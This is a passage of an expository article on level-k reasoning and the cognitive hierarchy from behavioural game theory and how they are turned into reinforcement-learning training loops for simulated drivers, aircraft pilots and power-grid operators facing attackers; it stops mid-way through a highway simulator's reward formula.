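# Level-k reasoning as a way to train simulated drivers that respond to one another

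## What level-k reasoning is and how it becomes a training procedure

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people decide when the result depends on what others decide at the same moment. It comes from behavioural game theory, the part of economics that compares the predictions of game theory with what people do in experiments. The model sorts players by how many steps they take in reasoning about what others will do. A level-0 player takes none and follows some simple habit. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level-0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

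Economists developed the level-k model in the 1990s to explain laboratory results. Since about 2011, engineers have used it to build simulated pilots and drivers that react to one another. Showing that a self-driving car is safe takes millions of miles of testing, and a simulator can replace some of it if the simulated cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Each level in such a simulator is a program that learns to drive by practising against copies of the level below.

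### Guessing two thirds of the average

The usual introduction to level-k reasoning is a guessing game. Each player secretly picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Players who pick at random average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-n player guesses 50 × (2/3)ⁿ.

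In standard game theory, the answer is instead 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If everybody sees this, nobody goes above 66.7, and then a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either. The argument repeats until only 0 remains. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. But to rely on it, a player has to trust that all the others have followed the argument to its end and trust each other to have done so.

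### How many steps people take

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 166 people play the game in ten sessions of 15 to 18 players. The target was two thirds of the average in four sessions, one half in three and four thirds in the remaining three. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round, and saw all the chosen numbers after each one.

In the two-thirds sessions, the average first guess was 36.73. Nobody in these or the one-half sessions chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell between the two, and only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or beyond.

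The four-thirds sessions are evidence against the idea that these players were eliminating numbers downward from 100, as the textbook does, and gave up early. With a target above 1 there is nothing to eliminate, yet the guesses still clustered around the steps that start from 50. The players who stopped early weren't doing badly either. In the two-thirds sessions, the best first guess, given what everyone else did, was about 25, which is close to the level-2 number, and a player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

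Guesses fell over the four rounds, but depth of reasoning did not increase. When steps are counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice stayed at two steps throughout.

It is hard to infer a person's rule from one guess, since several lines of thought could lead to a guess of 22. Other experimenters therefore gave each person a series of different games and withheld the results, so that nobody could learn along the way. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, used symmetric two-player games with three options for each player. According to a later survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, 38 of the 40 players fitted one type with a probability of at least 90%. Nine were level-1, six were level-0, five played the equilibrium with errors, and only one was level-2.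 The other 17 were "Worldly", a type that responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. A very similar experiment by Stahl and Wilson a year earlier, analysed without a Worldly type, had found 18 level-2 players, eight level-1 and nine equilibrium players. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the Worldly type overfits, because its definition contains numbers estimated from the same data. Either way, the share of level-2 players in such a study depends heavily on which other types the analyst allows.

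Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed their games so that the types would be hard to confuse. Each of 88 students played 16 guessing games against anonymous partners. Each player had their own target and their own lower and upper limits, which changed from game to game. Suppose your target is 0.7 times your partner's guess and your limits are 300 and 500, while your partner's target is 1.5 times your guess, with limits of 100 and 900. A level-1 player in your position takes the middle of the partner's range, 500, and guesses 350. A level-2 player expects the partner to take the middle of your range, 400, and guess 1.5 × 400 = 600, and so guesses 420. A level-3 player guesses 367.5, and the equilibrium guess is 500.

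Over 16 such games, each rule produces a distinctive pattern of answers. Of the 88 students, 43 came within half a unit of one type's number in at least seven games, each of which had between 200 and 800 possible answers. Twenty of them were level-1, twelve level-2, three level-3, and eight played the equilibrium. A statistical analysis of all 88, with a check that removed doubtful classifications, left 27 at level-1, 17 at level-2, one at level-3, 11 at equilibrium and two of other types. This is the cleanest laboratory evidence for level-k, but the remaining 30 students, about a third, did not fit any type well.

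These findings may not carry over to the road, for two reasons. First, a person's level does not seem to be a fixed trait. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014) estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between them. Crawford and colleagues think people stop reasoning early mainly because they expect others to do so, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Second, the experiments measure how people respond to a game they have hardly seen before, whereas most drivers have merged onto a highway many hundreds of times. Crawford and colleagues point out that behaviour tends to drift toward equilibrium with enough experience of similar games. The experiments therefore make low levels a reasonable guess for human drivers, but only traffic data can show whether the guess is right.

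### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, defined

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a given behaviour of the others. Write π₀ for the level-0 policy, the fixed, non-strategic rule from which the hierarchy starts. Then for every k from 1 upward,

πₖ = best response to πₖ₋₁,

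where πₖ₋₁ is the policy of all the other agents. The modeller chooses π₀, and apart from ties everything above it follows.

As a small example, two cars meet at a narrow gap, and each driver chooses Go or Yield at the same moment. Each cell in the table gives the row car's reward.

| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10 (crash) | 3 |
| **Yield** | 1 | 0 (both wait) |

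Suppose the level-0 policy is to always go. Against a level-0 car, Go scores −10 and Yield scores 1, so level-1 yields. Against a level-1 car, Go scores 3 and Yield scores 0, so level-2 goes. Level-3 then yields, and higher levels keep alternating. Each level responds optimally to the one below it, but two level-2 cars that meet will crash, and two level-1 cars will wait for each other forever.

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually assume that a level-0 player chooses uniformly at random, and they estimate that almost no real people do this. Crawford and colleagues conclude that level-0 exists mainly in the minds of level-1 players. In a simulator, however, somebody has to write the level-0 driver as working code, and the level-1 driver will learn from whatever that code does.

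A level-k player crudely assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposes replacing this assumption, partly because it produces the alternating behavior just seen between the cars. The same pattern appears in a market-entry game, where entering is profitable only if not too many others enter. Under pure level-k, players at odd levels enter when demand is high and stay out when it is low, and players at even levels do the reverse. Real players enter more often as demand rises, and the increase is fairly smooth.

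In the cognitive hierarchy, an agent responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Let f(h) be the true share of level-h players in the population. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but ignores the possibility that anyone reasons as far or further, and so believes that the share of level-h players is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k.

Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, for the share of people who take k steps of reasoning. They argue that each further step strains working memory more, so the ratio of people who take k steps to people who take k−1 should be proportional to 1/k. That assumption yields the Poisson formula, which leaves only τ, the average number of steps, to estimate.

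Across 60 games, the median estimate of τ was 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for new games. At that value, about 22% of players are level-0, 33% level-1, 25% level-2, 13% level-3, and the rest higher. Estimates varied between groups of players. In guessing games, τ was about 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists.

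Now put the two cars into this model with τ = 1.5. A level-2 driver believes that 40% of other drivers are level-0, who go, and 60% are level-1, who yield. Go is then worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 3 = −2.2, and Yield is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The level-2 driver yields, where under pure level-k it went. Higher levels give level-0 a smaller and smaller weight, but never a small enough one:

| Level | Believed share of level-0 | Value of Go | Value of Yield | Choice |
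|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −10 | 1 | Yield |
| 2 | 40% | −2.2 | 0.4 | Yield |
| 3 | 27.6% | −0.59 | 0.28 | Yield |
| 4 | 23.9% | −0.10 | 0.24 | Yield |
| 5 | 22.7% | 0.04 | 0.23 | Yield |

Going is the better choice only when the other car goes less than 3 times in 14 (21.4%). With τ = 1.5, drivers at every level above 0 believe that at least 22.3% of the others are level-0, so they all yield. The levels no longer alternate between going and yielding, and reasoning drivers no longer crash into each other, though two who meet still wait for each other. The result is also rather sensitive to τ. With τ = 2, a level-3 driver believes that only 20% of the others are level-0, so Go is worth 0.4 against 0.2 for Yield, and the driver goes.

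Researchers have not settled which of the two models describes people better. Camerer and colleagues found that pure level-k fits their data about as well as the mixture does. Crawford and colleagues know of no experiment that separates the two by people's choices. However, when Costa-Gomes and Crawford recorded which hidden numbers their subjects looked up, the searches matched pure level-k. Engineers have a separate reason to like the mixture, because a driver trained against several kinds of traffic should cope better with unfamiliar traffic.

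### Reinforcement learning, as far as drivers need it

In the two-car game, a driver can find the best response by comparing two numbers. A highway driver makes many small decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so nobody can write down the best response. Engineers find it with reinforcement learning, which learns a policy by trial and error from rewards.

The learner observes a state, such as the distances and speeds of nearby cars. It takes an action, such as braking or changing lane, and receives a reward, a number defined in advance by the designer. A crash might bring a large penalty and slow driving a small one. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count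 for less. This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which a single agent acts and the same action in the same state always leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

Many of the systems in this field use a method that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each step the learner nudges its estimate toward what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

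Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far each try moves the estimate. The two-car game has no next state. With α = 0.1 and both estimates starting at zero, trying Go once against a car that goes gives −10 and moves the estimate for Go to −1. Trying Yield once gives 1 and moves its estimate to 0.1. After many tries the estimates settle near −10 and 1, and the policy is to take the action with the higher estimate, which is Yield.

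A table of such estimates works for two cars and two actions. For a busy road the table would be enormous, so deep Q-learning (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. The network also gives sensible estimates for situations that resemble those in its training data. During training, DQN stores past experiences and learns from random samples of them.

The learner also has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they are. In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, Albaba and Yildiz (2020) trained highway drivers with DQN. The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a "temperature" that falls from 50 to 1. In the two-car example, if Q is −10 for Go and 1 for the alternative, the learner picks Go about 45% of the time at a temperature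 of 50 and about once in 60,000 tries at a temperature of 1. The resulting policy gives probabilities over actions, so it suits modelling human drivers, who do not all do the same thing in the same situation.

### The training loop

Using DQN to find best responses turns the level-k hierarchy into a training procedure. Albaba and Yildiz describe the steps below, and other systems follow the same outline with small changes.

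1. Write the level-0 policy by hand and fix it.
2. Fill a simulated road with cars that all follow the level-0 policy.
3. Put one new car among them, the ego driver, which starts with no skill and picks its actions at random.
4. Train the ego driver with DQN, while the policies of all the other cars stay as they are.
5. When the training ends, save the ego driver's policy as level-1.
6. Give every surrounding car a copy of level-1, put in a fresh ego driver, train it, and save the result as level-2. Repeat up to the highest level wanted.

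After training, the engineer has a small set of drivers and can put them on one road together. Traffic that combines reasoning levels is called mixed traffic. The drivers all decide at the same time, and each runs only its own saved network, so simulating a crowded road takes little computation. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) changes step 6 by filling the road with a random mix of all the lower levels, which makes its scheme a cognitive hierarchy with equal weights.

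The two-car example shows that a driver learns to respond only to the traffic it trains with. In the first pass, the traffic always goes, and the ego driver learns to yield. In the second pass, the traffic consists of these level-1 cars, which always yield. The new ego driver tries Go, receives 3 every time, and never receives the −10 for a crash. Its estimate for Go is correct for that traffic, but it uses the same estimate when it meets another level-2 car, and both cars go. The level-1 driver, in turn, has never met a car that waits. Because a level-k driver is a best response only to level k−1, engineers also check collision rates for other pairings.

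Engineers often call the surrounding cars "frozen", but only their policy is fixed. A frozen car still reacts, and may brake if the ego driver cuts in front of it. Fixing the policy makes the problem tractable. Suppose both cars in the example learned at once. The ego driver finds that Go earns 3 because the other car happens to be yielding. Meanwhile, the other car has found the same thing and starts to go, so Go now earns −10. What both drivers had learned about Go is out of date. This breaks the basic condition of a Markov decision process, that an action in a given state always has the same outcome probabilities.

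With the other cars' policies fixed, the condition holds again. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the simulator's physics, the chance of reaching state s′ when the ego driver does a and the others do b. The others choose b in state s with the fixed probability πₖ₋₁(b | s). So the ego driver faces

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πₖ₋₁(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. This is an ordinary transition rule with no other learner in it, and the other drivers have become part of the environment, like the road surface. Any standard single-agent method will then do. The saving is large. The agents of Bouton and colleagues choose among six actions, so ten of them have about 60 million joint choices at every step, while a single ego driver in frozen traffic compares six.

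A drawback is that the k training runs for level-k must happen in order, because each run uses the drivers trained in the previous one as traffic. Each of Bouton and colleagues' runs took about an hour on a single processor, so their five levels took about five hours. Errors also carry over to higher levels. DQN finds only an approximate best response, and if the level-1 driver has picked up an odd habit, the level-2 driver will learn to exploit it as though all drivers had it.

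### Whether the levels settle down

If training against level-k traffic produces the level-k policy again, that policy is a best response to itself. When every driver on the road follows it, no driver can gain by being the only one to change, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. So if the sequence of levels converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but Bouton and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed.

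The levels converge in the guessing game, where the guesses 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 continue toward 0, but not in the two-car game. The two-car game has three equilibria. In two of them, one car goes and the other yields. In the third, each car goes with probability 3/14, which makes going and yielding equally good. The training loop as described gives every car the same policy, so it cannot assign one car to go and the other to yield. It cannot reach the third equilibrium either, because the best response is always to yield when traffic goes with probability above 3/14 and always to go when the probability is below 3/14. Each new level therefore jumps from one side of 3/14 to the other.

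A different level-0 policy can fix this. Suppose the level-0 rule gives the car on the main road the right of way over the car from the side road, and the engineer trains a separate policy for each position. The level-1 driver on the main road learns to go because the other car yields, and the level-1 driver on the side road learns to yield because the other car goes. Level-1 is then identical to level-0, so the sequence settles at the first step in an equilibrium where the cars neither crash nor wait forever. The level-0 rule can therefore determine the outcome before any training.

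Separate roles do not always help, though. Crawford and colleagues analyse an escape in which a fugitive and the pursuers each choose to ride north or south. Both sides slightly prefer the south because it is warmer, but the fugitive cares most about avoiding the pursuers. At level-1 both ride south. At level-2 the fugitive goes north while the pursuers still go south, and at level-3 both go north. At level-4 the fugitive goes south and the pursuers go north, and level-5 is the same as level-1. The choices repeat every four levels, so further training would not end the cycle.

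The cognitive hierarchy is steadier than pure level-k because the mixture changes less and less from one level to the next. Camerer and colleagues prove that once some level plays a pure equilibrium strategy, all higher levels play it too. They also warn that their model does not reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if the average number of steps grows without limit. In the two-car game with τ = 1.5, every level above level-0 yields, but this is not an equilibrium because any one driver would gain by going while the others yield. Policies that stop changing from one level to the next are therefore guaranteed to be an equilibrium under pure level-k, but not under the cognitive hierarchy.

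The sequence of levels may never settle, so engineers usually rely on laboratory evidence of how far people reason to decide where to stop. Albaba and Yildiz stop at level 3 because people in some experiments reasoned no further. Bouton and colleagues argue that if people reason to level 2 or 3, an autonomous car that has to anticipate them needs no more than level 4.

The main alternative to level-k training is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of its current self. Self-play needs one long training run instead of several, but the ego driver must adapt to other drivers that keep changing as it learns. It also produces only one policy, rather than a set of drivers at different reasoning levels to fill a simulated road.

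## Aircraft pilots and power-grid operators: the first uses

The training loop grew out of aviation safety research at NASA's Ames Research Center. Ritchie Lee and David Wolpert wanted to predict what two pilots do when their aircraft are close to colliding, and their 2011 model used level-k reasoning but no reinforcement learning. They added reinforcement learning a year later, with colleagues from Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere, to study attacks on a power grid. Yildiray Yildiz, another researcher at Ames, then applied the combined method to aviation and increased the number of pilots from two to 50. His group at Bilkent University in Turkey later modeled 180 pilots and then applied the method to road traffic.

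### Two pilots and a collision warning

Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a device that tracks nearby aircraft. When another aircraft is on a dangerous course, TCAS issues an advisory, such as a command to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the device, the units coordinate to give the pilots different directions. The designers of TCAS assumed that every pilot would wait five seconds and then carry out the advisory exactly.

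Few pilots respond to collision-avoidance advisories as quickly and strongly as the system assumes. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which only 13% of responses fitted that assumption. In 64% of cases the aircraft moved in the right direction, but too slowly or too gently. In the other 23% it moved in the opposite direction, though some of those pilots may have been flying by sight. In interviews, pilots said their main priorities were avoiding a collision, staying on course, and following the advisory when unsure, so a pilot who believes an alarm is false has a reason to ignore it.

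Lee and Wolpert describe such an encounter as a "semi network-form game". It is based on a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities influence which. Most of the nodes are chance nodes, whose probabilities the modeller specifies in advance. They include the true positions and speeds of the aircraft, the noisy information that reaches each pilot and each TCAS unit, the advisories, and the outcome. The other two are decision nodes, one for each pilot. The modeller specifies only what each pilot wants, and a theory of choice has to supply the probabilities of the pilot's possible choices. The game is called "semi" because each player controls only one decision node.

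The pilot's decision is a vertical speed *a*, anywhere from 50 feet per second down to 50 up. Its value to the pilot is

u = α₁ log(δ + d) − α₂ |v − a| − α₃ |T − a|,

where d is the closest distance between the two aircraft during the encounter, v is the current vertical speed, T is the advised one, and δ is a small constant. The three terms match the three priorities from the interviews, and the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ fall in that order. The logarithm makes a lost foot of separation matter more when the aircraft are already close.

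### Choosing from a handful of samples

A pilot would have to average over everything that might be happening in the other cockpit to find an exact best response. Lee and Wolpert assume that people use a cruder three-step method, which they call a "level-K relaxed strategy".

1. Draw M candidate moves at random.
2. For each candidate, draw M′ possible versions of the encounter that fit what the pilot knows. Each version includes a move by the other pilot, who reasons one level lower.
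3. Score every version with the formula above, average the M′ scores for each candidate, and choose the candidate with the highest average.

With M = 5 and M′ = 10, for example, a pilot considers five vertical speeds and weighs each by imagining ten outcomes. If both numbers grow without limit, the pilot always finds the best move. If M is 1, the pilot has nothing to compare and acts at random. M and M′ thus limit the pilot's rationality separately from its level. Behaviour also varies, because two identical pilots in the same situation will draw different samples and may act differently.

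All the simulated pilots were level-2. Their reasoning starts from a level-0 pilot, who picks a vertical speed from a bell curve centred on the advisory, with a standard deviation of 20 feet per second. A level-0 pilot told to climb at 25 feet per second will descend about one time in ten.

Sampling can lead a player to choose an obviously worse move. Suppose a player's score is their own number minus the opponent's, so a higher number is always better. The player compares 5 and 6, imagining that the opponent plays 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The scores are 4 and 3, so the player wrongly picks 5. Lee and Wolpert avoid this by using the same imagined circumstances for every candidate move, as long as the player's own move cannot affect them. If the opponent plays 2 in both cases, the scores are 3 and 4, and the player picks 6. This version, which they call "d-relaxed", also needs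 fewer samples, and their simulations use a form of it.

In these simulations each pilot acts only once, on receiving the advisory, and the aircraft responds five seconds later. Lee and Wolpert averaged 1,800 encounters for each setting and measured safety by the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding noise to the pilots' own view of the situation reduced separation much faster than adding noise to the TCAS sensors. They suggest that a funder might use such a result to choose between better cockpit displays and better sensors. Separation grew with larger safety buffers in TCAS, and with larger M and M′. They also tested horizontal advisories, which TCAS does not give. Choosing the best of five turns for one aircraft increased the average separation and shifted the whole distribution upward, compared with telling both pilots to keep their heading.

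Most of these results follow from the model's setup, since pilots who care more about collisions or think harder will stay further apart. The ranking of displays above sensors is less obvious, but it depends on weights and noise levels that Lee and Wolpert set by hand. They did not check whether their simulated pilots reproduce the Boston split of 13, 64 and 23%, and they caution that the findings need verification with calibrated parameters.

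### From one decision to a policy

Sampling gets expensive quickly. A level-2 player imagines level-1 players, who in turn sample their own encounters. With N players at level K, one round of decisions takes

N + N(N−1) + N(N−1)² + … + N(N−1)^(K−1)

runs of the procedure. That is 4 runs for two pilots at level 2, but 2,500 for 50 pilots. Time has the same effect as extra players, because every new moment adds another decision for each person. Two players who each make 100 decisions in a row have 200 decision nodes between them, which at level 2 means 40,000 runs.

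Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, removed the dependence on time. In their version, each player's only real decision is which policy to choose at the start and follow for the whole game. The opponent follows a fixed policy one level lower, so finding the best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as in the training loop. They call this "level-K reinforcement learning" and describe it as the first level-k model of play extended over time.

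The change removed M and M′, so the players' limits now came from their low levels and from how little they could observe and remember. A player also could not correct a wrong belief about the opponent during the game. Lee and colleagues accept this for short encounters between people with little experience of the situation. Like Crawford and colleagues, they expect experienced players to come closer to an equilibrium.

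### Fifty pilots, then 180

*Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios Using Game Theory* (Yildiz, Agogino and Brat, 2013) applied the method to 50 aircraft converging on one sector of airspace. The pilots had to keep their aircraft apart using ADS-B, a satellite-based technology through which aircraft share their positions and velocities. The airspace was modelled as a flat grid of 80 by 80 points. At each step, an aircraft moved to a neighbouring point, either straight ahead or diagonally to the left or right.

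A level-0 pilot flew on a fixed heading whatever the others did. The reward for a learning pilot had five parts:

- a penalty for each aircraft at the same grid point, which counted as a violation of separation
- a penalty for each aircraft at a neighbouring point
- a bonus for getting closer to the destination
- a term for the distance from the assigned path
- a penalty for changing heading, because people prefer to do nothing if they can

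Each simulated pilot saw only whether another aircraft was about to occupy each of eight points in front of it. It also knew whether it was flying straight or diagonally, which move led best to the destination, which led best back to its path, and which move it had made last. This gives 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824 possible situations, few enough to list in a table.

Each pilot had only partial information, so Yildiz and colleagues used an algorithm that Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan designed for such learners. It repeatedly estimates the value of each action, then shifts the policy slightly toward the best one. For example, if three moves each have a probability of one third and the shift is 10%, the best move rises to 40% and the others fall to 30%. The finished policy can still assign probabilities to several moves.

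The work was mainly meant to show that the approach was feasible with 50 pilots. They could all share a few saved policies, so training took one run for level-1 and one for level-2, whereas sampling would have needed thousands of runs for a single round of moves. The trade-off was a crude model of the airspace, in which aircraft hopped between points and pilots could see nothing in between. Yildiz and colleagues published a journal version in 2014.

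Musavi removed the grid in *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a master's thesis that Yildiz supervised. The thesis addresses the problem that regulators keep unmanned aircraft out of ordinary airspace until someone shows that they are safe there, but nobody can collect data on shared airspace until regulators let them in. Simulation is a way around this, but earlier simulations had mostly used pilots who reacted in a predetermined way.

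Musavi's first scenario has 180 manned aircraft and one unmanned aircraft in an area of 600 by 300 kilometres. The starting positions, speeds and headings come from a flight-tracking website's record of Colorado on 11 March 2015. To represent denser future traffic, Musavi moved aircraft from different altitudes to a single altitude. Pilots could go straight or turn 45 degrees left or right, and could perceive intruders in six regions around them, which gave 421,875 possible situations. Albaba and Yildiz (2019) note in their review of this work, *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, that the Bayes net had been dropped by this stage and that the learning algorithm supplied the randomness instead.

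Musavi made 10% of the pilots level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2. These shares come from laboratory experiments whose subjects were not necessarily pilots. The unmanned aircraft, which did not use level-k reasoning, followed a flight plan and avoided others with one of two published "sense-and-avoid" algorithms, by Fasano and colleagues or by Mujumdar and Padhi. Both algorithms project the paths of the aircraft forward and command a change of velocity if they predict a conflict.

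### What the unmanned aircraft did to the traffic

The Fasano algorithm generally led to fewer violations of the required separation of five nautical miles, while the Mujumdar algorithm kept the unmanned aircraft closer to its planned path. With either algorithm, the outcome of a single encounter depended on the pilot's level. Level-1 pilots expect the other aircraft to fly straight on, so they do all the avoiding themselves. They left more room than level-2 pilots at three of the four approach angles tested, and strayed further from their own course.

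Musavi made the simulated pilots more cautious by raising the weight of safety relative to efficiency in their rewards. When one pilot met one unmanned aircraft, violations fell steadily as this weight increased. In the crowded airspace they fell at first and then rose, because pilots who swerved widely to avoid one conflict disturbed the aircraft around them. This effect is the best argument in the thesis for modelling all the pilots at once, because a simulator that tests aircraft two at a time would miss it.

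A second version of the simulator had 188 manned and three unmanned aircraft, and pilots could also climb and descend. The table of situations would have been too large, so Musavi used a neural network instead. This version also let pilots change their reasoning level, to fix a weakness that appears when two pilots reason at the same level. In one example, two level-1 pilots on converging paths each expected the other to fly straight on. They turned toward each other and passed within 0.5 nautical miles horizontally and 991 feet vertically. They would have done just as well by not reacting. In a repeat of the encounter, one pilot watched the other for ten seconds, saw that the conflict remained and switched to level-2. The vertical gap then stayed above 1,000 feet, which counts as safe.

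Across 5,000 random encounters, pilots who could see ten nautical miles ahead violated separation in 11.9% of cases when one was exactly one level above the other. Most of these violations occurred in encounters that no manoeuvre could have resolved. When both pilots had the same level, they violated separation in 41.2% of cases. Pilots of equal level thus do badly together, as in the two-car game, and a population with fixed shares of each level contains many such pairs.

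The thesis also examines who should be responsible for avoiding a conflict. The safest arrangement was for the unmanned aircraft to do all the avoiding in the flat airspace, but for both sides to share the task in the version with altitude. Musavi does not explain the reversal. The vertical moves, the switching of levels, the learning method and the number of unmanned aircraft all changed between the two versions, so the cause cannot be isolated. The first result also depends on the simulation forcing manned aircraft to hold their heading when the unmanned aircraft was responsible, although the Boston figures suggest that some real pilots would not comply with such a rule.

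This is the only early study that compares its results directly with flight data, and the comparison is small. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, had used radar records to build a model of encounters between manned aircraft. From its published sample, Musavi took the five encounters in which neither aircraft changed speed or altitude and replayed them from the same starting points with level-k pilots. The paths were similar. In one case, the closest approach came after 42 seconds instead of 40, and the distance at that point differed by 0.05 nautical miles. But five encounters are too few to show that the proportion of pilots at each level is right, and Musavi tried no rival model on them, so a simpler rule for avoiding collisions might have matched just as well. Musavi says the validation is incomplete until data on real mixed airspace exist.

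### An attacker on the power grid

Lee and colleagues first tried level-K reinforcement learning on a conflict between a grid operator and an attacker. Their grid is a single line with three points: a substation, a group of customers, and a generator at the far end. The operator can raise or lower the substation's voltage by 2% at each step. The attacker has taken over the generator's reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no net work but shifts voltages along the line. The attacker earns a reward whenever the customers' voltage is more than 5% from normal. The operator's penalty grows with the square of the voltage deviations at the customers and at the generator.

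The level-0 operator moves the average of those two voltages toward normal at each step. The level-0 attacker uses a "drift-and-strike" rule, slowly changing the reactive power in one direction while the operator compensates, then suddenly changing it the other way. By then the operator has moved the substation's voltage in the direction that makes the strike worse, and needs several steps to undo that change.

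Against this attacker, the level-1 operator learned to stop compensating. When the attacker had a medium-sized generator, the operator held the substation's voltage 2% above normal, accepting a small loss at every step to avoid a large one. The level-1 attacker learned to exploit the level-0 operator's habits. With a small generator it could move the customers' voltage by only about 4%, which is harmless, but it timed its swings so that the operator's own corrections added another 2%. The level-2 operator learned to damp these swings by moving out of step with them. The level-2 attacker did no better than the level-1 attacker, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the attacker's policies may have been nearing a fixed point.

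In that study the operator knew that an attacker was present. Backhaus, Bent and colleagues, an overlapping team, made this uncertain in a follow-up, *Cyber-Physical Security* (2013). An attacker exists with probability p, and the operator has to guess whether one is present from a running record of whether voltages respond as expected to the operator's own changes. Backhaus and colleagues trained one level-1 operator with p = 0 and another with p = 0.5, then introduced an attacker halfway through a simulation. The first operator followed the drift and suffered the strikes. The second kept the voltage nearly steady, and the customers' voltage never left the safe range.

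Backhaus and colleagues trained operators with seven values of p, the chance of an attack, between 0.01 and 1. Operators trained with p below 0.1 did poorly because dangerous situations came up too seldom for the algorithm to estimate their value. Performance levelled off from 0.2 upward, so they trained all later operators at 0.2, even to simulate a grid where the chance of an attack was 1%.

Backhaus and colleagues then used the trained operators to judge whether the generator was worth having. A bigger generator supplies more energy, but it also gives an intruder more control over the voltage. With a 1% chance of an attack, each extra megawatt raised the operator's penalty by about 0.006 per minute. They counted a penalty of 1 as one disturbance, costing a single sensitive customer $300. The added disturbances therefore cost 0.006 × 60 × 300 = $108 an hour, against $80 for the energy,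 so the generator wasn't worth having. It would be if a disturbance cost less than about $222.

The calculation covers only level-1 operators facing the level-0 attacker they had trained against. Lee and colleagues had found that a level-1 attacker did better than a level-0 one against a level-1 operator, so such an attacker could make the generator costlier still. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) later replaced the single type of opponent with a cognitive hierarchy, in which the defender of a smart grid responds to several types of attacker at once.

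Neither Lee and colleagues nor Backhaus and colleagues used data from real operators or intruders. They wrote the level-0 rules, the rewards and the players' memories themselves, from knowledge of how grids work. Lee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour perhaps the most important next step. They argue that experiments with professional operators in realistic settings would yield too little data, so they propose putting the game on the internet for students, researchers and power engineers to play.

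## Highway drivers and the comparison with recorded traffic

Researchers had almost no data on real pilots or grid operators to check the simulated ones against, but they did have data on highway drivers. In 2005 a US government programme filmed traffic on two California freeways, US-101 and I-80, and used the film to record every car's position, speed and acceleration. When Yildiz, working with a group at the University of Michigan, moved the level-k method from aircraft to cars, they could use this record to compare simulated drivers with thousands of real ones.

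The comparison with recorded traffic came only after several years of work on the simulator. Oyler, Yildiz and colleagues (2016) showed in *A game theoretical model of traffic with multiple interacting drivers* that the training loop produces drivers who behave reasonably on a highway. The same group then used such drivers to test self-driving software (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016, *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*).

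### A three-lane simulator

Li and colleagues simulate up to 30 cars on a three-lane highway, all heading the same way at speeds between 62 and 98 km/h. At each step a driver picks one of seven actions: carry on as before, accelerate or brake gently (2.5 m/s²), accelerate or brake hard (5 m/s²), or move one lane to the left or right. A lane change takes two seconds, and a driver who has started one must finish it.

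A driver notices at most five other cars: the one straight ahead, and the nearest ones in front and behind in each neighbouring lane. The driver classes each car's distance as "close" (up to 21 metres), "nominal" (up to 42 metres) or "far", and its motion as "approaching", "stable" or "moving away". Together with the driver's own lane, these categories give 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible observations. Li and colleagues chose such coarse categories because human drivers cannot measure exact distances. They explain in the journal version that they left out the car directly behind because drivers generally trust it not to run into them, an assumption that almost all car-following models also make.

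The reward at each step is

R = 10,000c + 5v + h + e,

where

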